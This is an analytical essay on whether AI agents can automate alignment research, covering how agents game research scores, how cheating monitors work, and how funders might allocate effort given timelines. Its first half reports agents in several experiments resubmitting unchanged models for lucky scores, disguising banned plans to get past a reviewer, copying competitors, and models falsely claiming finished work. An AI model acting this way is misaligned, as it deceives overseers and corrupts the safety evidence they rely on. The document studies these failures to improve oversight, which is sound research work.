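Good forecasts would settle part of the dispute over deference, because the two sides probably disagree about facts as well as values. They may disagree about how often operators would abuse an obedient model, or how often an independent one would refuse reasonable requests. Reliable forecasts of both would leave them arguing mainly about the value of *w*. But many of the most important facts are about models more capable than any that exist. Nobody can score a forecast about such a model until a developer has built it, and by then the developer will already have chosen its training objective.

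## What goes wrong when a score stands in for the research question?

Agents make fast progress when they have a score to raise, but they can also raise it without answering the researchers' question. In both of Anthropic's experiments, some agents broke the rules to do this. Even when every agent follows the rules, a score can mislead people who think it measures more than it does.

### Cheating in the Anthropic experiments

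The April experiment was meant to find out how a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. Some agents found ways to predict the correct labels without solving that problem. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the programming data, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Others trained with many random seeds (arbitrary numbers that affect how a training run turns out) and kept the luckiest result.

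Wen and colleagues don't report how often this happened. None of them had predicted it, and when they blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Hidden tests also helped less than one might expect, because some of the shortcuts worked even on the harder problems and problems from other sources that the researchers had set aside. They therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

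In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues counted how often the agent cheated. After each search, an AI monitor split the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, into chunks and rated each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat). One chunk rated 4 or above was enough to flag the attempt, even if the cheat had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full.

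This process caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three in its search.

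The 2.4% is a rate per method, and a search tried about 160 methods on average. If each method had an independent 2.4% chance of involving cheating, 98% of searches that long would contain at least one case. The rate also leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, which nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden data.

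With weaker defences, cheating can affect the main result. In a pilot study, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an agent 12 scientific machine-learning tasks, along with the original researchers' code and data. The agent seriously gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by reporting its score on a favourable part of the test set. It could do this without bad intent because the original code often lacked a clear metric or a fixed split between training and test data.

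Other agents have behaved much better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model calls behind two papers that agents wrote, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of eleven people had expected them to cherry-pick. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which would be a different mistake. Two projects are too few to establish how common either problem is.

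### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its runs in detail. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, typically a couple of hundred over about 16 hours. The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without a competition. An AI judge then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

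One task was to teach a model invented groups of properties, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in missing ones. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done valuable work. But the copied conversations showed problems that the researcher had missed, although none of them ruined the result. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another was optimising directly for the held-out score. A third had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to benefit from noise, and said it would have stopped much sooner without the leaderboard.

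In another task, agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they couldn't score any higher, they built harder tests, used those to improve their methods, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. A repeat run went much the same way. Arcadia calls this by far the most successful of the three and thinks the agents did well because they could pursue the purpose of the task instead of its score. But the task was still checkable, since one can test whether a backdoor survives further training. The run is therefore evidence against having agents compete over a fixed score, but not against giving them checkable problems. People also had to verify the result, which was difficult because the agents' reports had become full of dense private jargon.

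The agents did badly on the open-ended task, which was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. AI judges scored the drafts, and the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so the agents kept resubmitting identical text. If a draft has a 5% chance of beating the leading draft each time, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 submissions. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a draft written by a human, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Agents in a second run, using a different Claude model, did the same.

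The setup may have encouraged this. The agents' original instructions were to maximise the score, which conflicted with the later requests, and Arcadia acknowledges that fixing the conclusion in advance may have signalled that misrepresentation was acceptable. Averaging several ratings of each draft would remove the reward for resubmitting it, but it wouldn't make the judges better at recognising good evidence.

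The researcher wrote off the second run, but the copied conversations showed that some agents had done real work, such as collecting data from a research forum. So people both overrated and underrated the work in these runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often agents cheat, and Arcadia's method partly relies on agents answering honestly. Still, the runs suggest that a rising score and an informed researcher's impression are both unreliable summaries of what agents did.

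### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail catastrophically, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, by producing a safety assessment that is confident and convincing but wrong. They imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents, each helping people decide whether the next one is safe. The research leads to an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Developers deploy that agent if the assessment is reassuring enough.

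It starts from the premise that a safety assessment depends on tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one. People's approval of an answer to such a question doesn't show that it is right.

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues replied that in their experiment an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. In the later version, they no longer call the benchmark objective, and they contrast it with "open-ended human judgment". They answer the premise about human judgement by choosing problems to which it mostly doesn't apply. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that training reduced a measured failure, but someone still has to judge what the scores imply about a future model.

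Carlsmith's broader answer to the same premise is that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people evaluate fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues think this success comes more from repeated correction than from good individual judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium carried light waves, until experiments and relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, because its first clear sign could be a dangerous model already in use. Carlsmith's answer therefore works best for questions that an experiment can settle before deployment.

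### Errors that reviewers miss

The next premise is that the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents can produce more research than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

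Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that errors are already common. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tests show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how much of it gets past reviewers, since the companies caught these cases.

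Most of the safeguards in the August experiment addressed this premise. The hidden tests and multiple benchmarks made narrow tricks less effective, and agents couldn't change their write-ups after seeing a result, so they couldn't invent a justification to fit it. Besides the monitor that looked for banned data, a second one rejected methods whose code didn't match the write-up.

In a side experiment, agents tried to raise a single jailbreak score. The methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had expected agents to exploit refusals, so they had set a limit in advance and rejected these methods. That limit would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure. Monitoring can also miss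 mistakes, because an agent can follow every rule and still draw the wrong conclusion from its results.

### Evidence that fails together

Even if every individual result is correct, people can combine the results badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. They then read ten papers, each with a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

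(0.2 / 0.8) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

a probability of about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The odds are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 1/40,

a probability of about 2.5%, or a hundred times higher. More papers based on the same theory would barely lower it. Credit models failed in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, because they estimated how often loans would default together from a period when house prices had only risen.

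Using many benchmarks addresses this premise only if the benchmarks have different flaws. In the August experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and ran and judged the audits. If these models share a blind spot, several of the checks could fail at once. The benchmarks that use fixed rules instead of an AI judge provide some protection, and auditors from another developer would too.

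The argument's final step is that people will trust the combined evidence too much. One commenter on the paper doubted this, because people who know that AI-generated research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity, with millions of AI-written papers changing people's minds no more than thousands of human ones would. But to give the ten papers the right weight, a reader would have to know that they share a theory and roughly how likely that theory is to be wrong. General distrust of AI research doesn't provide either piece of information. Arcadia's researchers knew that agents cheat, and they still misjudged individual runs.

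Bowkis and colleagues suggest that people could still automate alignment research by training agents on easier tasks and studying when the skill carries over, or by dividing hard judgements into parts that people can check. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. This would leave people much less to review and fewer correlations to untangle. However, the score treats the original conclusions as correct, so an error running through all the original research would remain.

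### Which line of research is more exposed?

Most of the documented cheating comes from research on training, probably because agents have spent the most time raising scores there. But some interpretability scores were already uninformative before any agent tried to game them.

Comparisons with random baselines reveal this weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce features with label scores surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a real model but fixed part of the SAE at random values, either the features' directions or their patterns of activation:

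| Score | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting properties with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The labels in these tests may be accurate even for random directions, which can also respond to something a person would recognise. But a trained SAE beat the random baseline by just 0.03 on interpretability, so an agent could score almost as well as the SAE without finding the concepts that the model had learned. Researchers could reward only the improvement over a random baseline, which takes little computing power to measure.

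Empty results are easier to expose in training research than in interpretability. If a method reduces sycophancy only on its benchmarks, new conversations with the model can reveal this. The August audits were a test of this kind. Interpretability researchers have no equally direct way to check a claim that a model has no hidden goal. But errors in training research can do more damage. Training on a flawed honesty score can teach a model to appear honest, whereas a wrong interpretability label doesn't change the model.

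A safety assessment would probably use evidence from both lines of research, and it would be stronger if the two kinds of evidence failed for different reasons. In the example above, suppose that five papers rely on a theory about behaviour and five on a separate theory about internal activity, and that each theory has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The probability of scheming falls from about 2.5% to 0.4%, with no additional papers. This benefit shrinks if agents train a model using the same probes that auditors later use to inspect it, because the model may learn to pass the probes without becoming safer. Developers would need to keep some interpretability tools out of training, just as researchers keep a held-out test away from the agents.

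## Should checkability or timelines decide where people and money go?

Funders of alignment research have to decide which work to pay for now and which to leave until later. They often rely on forecasts of when AI will be able to do the research itself. The claim about interpretability suggests they could also consider whether people can check the results.

### The timelines argument

*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. According to the timelines argument, if a developer may build a dangerous model within a year or two, funders should back the work that will be useful soonest. That could be a probe that a company can add to its monitoring this year, or a training method that reduces a known failure. If such a model is ten years away, funders can back slower, foundational work, such as a complete account of how a model computes its answers, or a theory of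 what models should value.

This argument doesn't favour either line of research, because both include quick and slow projects. It also assumes that the same amount of work gets done every year. Suppose ten researchers have two years left, and AI makes them ten times as productive for the last six months. They do 15 researcher-years of work in the first 18 months and the equivalent of 50 in the last six, or 77% of the total. Short timelines could then favour some of the slower foundational work, if that work is what makes the last six months useful.

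### How fast is AI research speeding up?

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

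The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

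Agents do less well on the work researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

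In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this report to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated the pace. He compares estimates of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's data. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents would reach the same level on real work about 18 months later if they improved as fast there as on METR's tasks. Naam thinks they are improving much more slowly. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as researchers delegating tasks that turn out to be impossible.

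The evidence from Anthropic suggests a faster pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to the company. On benchmarks with clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of this. Outsiders can't check that judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

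METR's assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September.

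These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the same forecasters wrote that their timelines had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's assessment less than three months later. They may well have been right to change their minds, but a research group that hires people for two years can't reorganise every time a forecast changes.

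### Why a single date can't settle the allocation

Even if everyone agreed that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in January 2028, a funder still wouldn't know what to pay for in 2027. The arrival date depends on the last important research skill that AI learns, but the best use of people until then depends on which skills it learns first. For example, forecasters who agree on the date could disagree about whether agents will design good safety tests by mid-2027 or only at the very end. Those who expect agents to learn this late would recommend hiring people to design tests, while the others would advise against it.

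OpenAI estimates that, in the November data, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs and serves models. The kind of task seems to matter more than its length, since success fell only from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on tasks twice as long. Neither kind of work is exclusive to interpretability or to training-objective research, so the figures don't show which line of research is ahead, only that a project's average success rate can hide large differences between its tasks.

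The difference may be even larger for work without a clear test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the conceptual part of alignment research. But models are improving at evaluation design too. METR rates recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

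Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason to be cautious about extending the fast trends to such work. The benchmarks that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

### Dividing eleven researcher-years

If agents speed up checkable work most, whether people and money should go to that work depends on how its results combine with those of other work.

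Suppose a funder has 11 researcher-years to divide between two kinds of work, A and B. Without AI, each researcher-year produces one unit of results, but AI multiplies the output of work on A by ten. If the funder assigns *a* researcher-years to A and *b* to B, with *a* + *b* = 11, the results are 10*a* units of A and *b* units of B.

If each unit is equally useful on its own, the total value is 10*a* + *b*, and the funder should spend all 11 years on A. This gives 110 units, compared with 11 if everything goes to B.

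Now suppose that each unit of A is useful only together with a unit of B. For example, A might produce training methods and B the tests that show whether the methods work. The value is then the smaller of 10*a* and *b*. It is highest when the two are equal, so the best split is one year on A and ten on B, which gives a value of 10. Spending everything on A gives zero. Before AI, the best split was 5.5 years each, so in this case the tenfold speed-up is a reason to move people *away* from the work that AI speeds up.

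In an intermediate case, more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of the other. A simple model of this is √(10*a* × *b*). The ten multiplies the result by √10 for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best.

| How the results combine | Value with AI | Best split before AI (A / B) | Best split with AI (A / B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each is useful alone | 10*a* + *b* | Any | 11 / 0 |
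| Each partly replaces the other | √(10*a* × *b*) | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Each needs the other | Smaller of 10*a* and *b* | 5.5 / 5.5 | 1 / 10 |

The same tenfold speed-up can therefore justify spending everything on A, changing nothing, or spending almost everything on B. A funder who knows only that agents are good at some kind of work doesn't know whether to hire more people for it.

A and B don't correspond to interpretability and training-objective research, since both lines contain work of each kind.

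### When checkable work can wait

The example assumes AI can already help. If that help comes later, the funder also has to decide when to do A. Suppose A is a project that takes ten researcher-years today but one after a tenfold speed-up, and finishing it is worth as much as 20 researcher-years of work on B. A team has ten researcher-years to use now and one more shortly before a deadline.

If the team does A first and then spends the last year on B, the value is 20 + 1 = 21. If it works on B first and the speed-up arrives in time, it can still finish A in the last year, for a value of 10 + 20 = 30. But if the speed-up comes too late, the team can't finish A, and the value is only 10 + 1 = 11. Waiting is better on average if the chance *q* that the speed-up arrives in time satisfies

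30*q* + 11(1 − *q*) > 21,

which means *q* must be more than 10/19, or about 53%.

Timelines matter, but the team needs a forecast for the specific work it might postpone. A 60% chance that agents can search for training methods by the deadline would be a reason to postpone that search. A 60% chance that they can do research in general is less useful for this decision, because the search might become easy to automate much earlier than other research. Postponing work also makes less sense if people need its results to do other work well. For instance, researchers who design audits may need to know which interpretability tools work before they can choose what to test.

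### Three views of where to invest

Wen and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who ran the April experiment, want to give AI the problems whose solutions can be scored, because human researchers are scarce. They say each hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is taken from the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. They think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and they want people to find metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. This matches the case in the example where each kind of work needs the other.

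Their plan depends on agents freeing people's time. In mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, OpenAI published a large set of AI results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI's researchers also complain about "AI slop" and agents' research judgement. If people spend the hours that agents save them reading poor results, they won't have more time for risky ideas.

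Cotton-Barratt agrees that AI will do a lot of empirical alignment research, but he doesn't think speeding this up is a priority, because companies are already building similar agents for research on making AI more capable. He would rather fund what complements this alignment research, especially better specifications of what researchers should measure or aim for. He also thinks it would probably be good to speed up the automation of conceptual research, although this could contribute to some dangerous technologies.

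His argument is about how soon the agents will be available, not whether alignment researchers will be able to use them. A company with capable agents may put nearly all of them to work on its next product. Alignment researchers will still need access, computing power and problems they have prepared for agents. Funding these would be consistent with his advice, because none of them requires making the agents more capable.

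Carlsmith puts more weight on doing the checkable work early because he wants to use it to learn how people can evaluate everything else. He worries most that AI will speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. In that scenario, postponing the checkable work until it takes less effort would be a mistake because it would also delay the research that depends on it.

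Under all three positions, people have a large role in working out how to evaluate research. The positions differ mainly on whether to fund faster progress now on problems where results can already be scored. Carlsmith's answer is better if later research depends on those results, and Cotton-Barratt's is better if capabilities companies will soon make the same progress anyway.

Funders can also try to lengthen the timeline. Carlsmith treats restraint in building more capable AI as essential even if automated alignment research goes well. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If such a slowdown is achievable, funders might achieve more by helping to add a year than by dividing the work better within the current timeline.

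### Work that nobody counts

The most common objection to following checkability is that funders will neglect important work that is hard to measure. The example with 11 researcher-years shows how this could happen even with honest accounting. Suppose each kind of work needs the other, and the funder starts from the best split, with one year on A and ten on B. If the funder moves one year from B to A, A results double from 10 to 20. A funder who counts published results would see a large improvement, but the value of the whole programme would fall from 10 to 9.

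Some of the uncounted work matters a great deal. Anthropic lists better ways of measuring alignment among the research it would like to see. It calls several of the questions extremely subtle and in many cases "vague or ill-defined", but says they might be critical to future decisions about deploying models. For example, a model might be capable of causing great harm but behave well in the laboratory, and somebody would have to decide what further evidence would justify releasing it.

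The objection doesn't make vagueness a reason to fund work. Some conceptual research leads nowhere, and it is hard to tell which. Funders could ask for intermediate products that other people can use, such as a new benchmark, a prediction about how a training method will generalise, or an experiment that would distinguish between two theories. They could then support work on hard questions without judging it by the number of results.

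### Computing power as a limit

Agents can't run more experiments than the available computers allow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's assessment of Anthropic to show how much this could matter. A model's overall capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power that developers use to train it. If better algorithms alone are to make capabilities improve twice as fast, algorithmic progress has to become about two to three times faster. But finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, then

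research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Doubling or tripling research output without more experiments requires four to nine times as much labour, because labour has to grow with the square of output. Cotra's rough guess for today is about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

The same formula changes the allocation example. If A depends on experiments and nobody buys more computing power, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies its output by only √10, or about 3.2. If the two kinds of work need each other, the best split becomes about 2.6 years on A and 8.4 on B, instead of 1 and 10. A funder might also get more from buying processors than from hiring people, since doubling the computing power would raise A's output by 41%.

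This limit would matter little for testing feature labels or for short training runs like those in Anthropic's August experiment, but it would matter a lot for studying failures that appear only in long runs. If most important questions about training objectives need long runs, that strengthens the claim that AI will speed up interpretability research more than research on training objectives.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a hard limit on computing power. He takes this as evidence against the strongest versions of the objection that computing power limits progress, but still thinks it could become a bottleneck later. Alignment researchers outside the large companies may reach that point sooner because they have fewer processors.

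Agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which comes to $576,000 over 240 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an independent research group might. Such a group may have to choose between hiring another researcher and paying for enough agents for the researchers it already employs.

### Training people before automation arrives

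People who can judge alignment research take years to train, and automating that research may require them from the start. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Developers need those examples and experts to train agents to do alignment research, or to get good research out of agents already capable of it. If funders wait until agents are ready before training experts, there may be too few people who can tell whether the agents' results are right.

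Short timelines make this investment harder to justify. A student who starts a two-year training programme in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2028. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, so the student had about even odds of finishing first. By November, he and his colleagues expected it in 2027, during the student's first year. A funder who followed their forecasts would have changed their mind about funding the student within three months.

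A funder could reduce this risk with shorter programmes, or by retraining people who already do related work. A researcher who has spent years tuning training methods knows many of the ways a score can mislead, and could probably learn to design evaluations in much less than two years. The human advantage in this work may not last, given how much models have improved at it in the past year. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in research ideas. But METR needed experienced staff to recognise that the models' evaluations weren't useful, and someone will have to judge later evaluations too.

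### Which facts would favour which allocation?

Researchers could test several of these disagreements directly. The table lists findings that would change how best to spend a budget, and a possible way to look for each.

| Finding | Possible test | Where it would favour spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More checkable results lead to better safety decisions without other changes | Give auditors twice as many feature labels or circuits, and see whether they find more planted problems | AI agents on checkable work |
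| Methods that score well often fail on new tests | Compare how several independent benchmarks rank the same methods | People who design evaluations |
| Ordinary new agents do alignment experiments as well as specially built ones | Give both the same new problems and computing power | Preparing problems and metrics, while waiting for better agents |
| Later research depends on early checkable results | Have teams design audits with and without those results | Checkable work now |
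| Experiments often wait for processors | Double the computing power for some teams and the number of agents for others | Computing power |
| Experts find agents' evaluations as useful as people's | Have experts rate both without knowing who wrote them | AI agents on evaluations, and people on choosing targets |

None of these tests requires a forecast of when AI will automate all research. Several would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, since a 2025 finding about evaluation design would already be out of date.

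A funder who has to decide before this evidence exists can still limit the damage from being wrong. In the example with 11 researcher-years, putting them all into A is best if each kind of work is useful alone, but achieves nothing if each needs the other. Using one year for A and ten for B is best if each needs the other, but achieves only 20 out of a possible 110 if each is useful alone. An even split achieves 55% of the maximum in both cases (60.5 out of 110 if each is useful alone, and 5.5 out of 10 if each needs the other). No other split guarantees a higher share.
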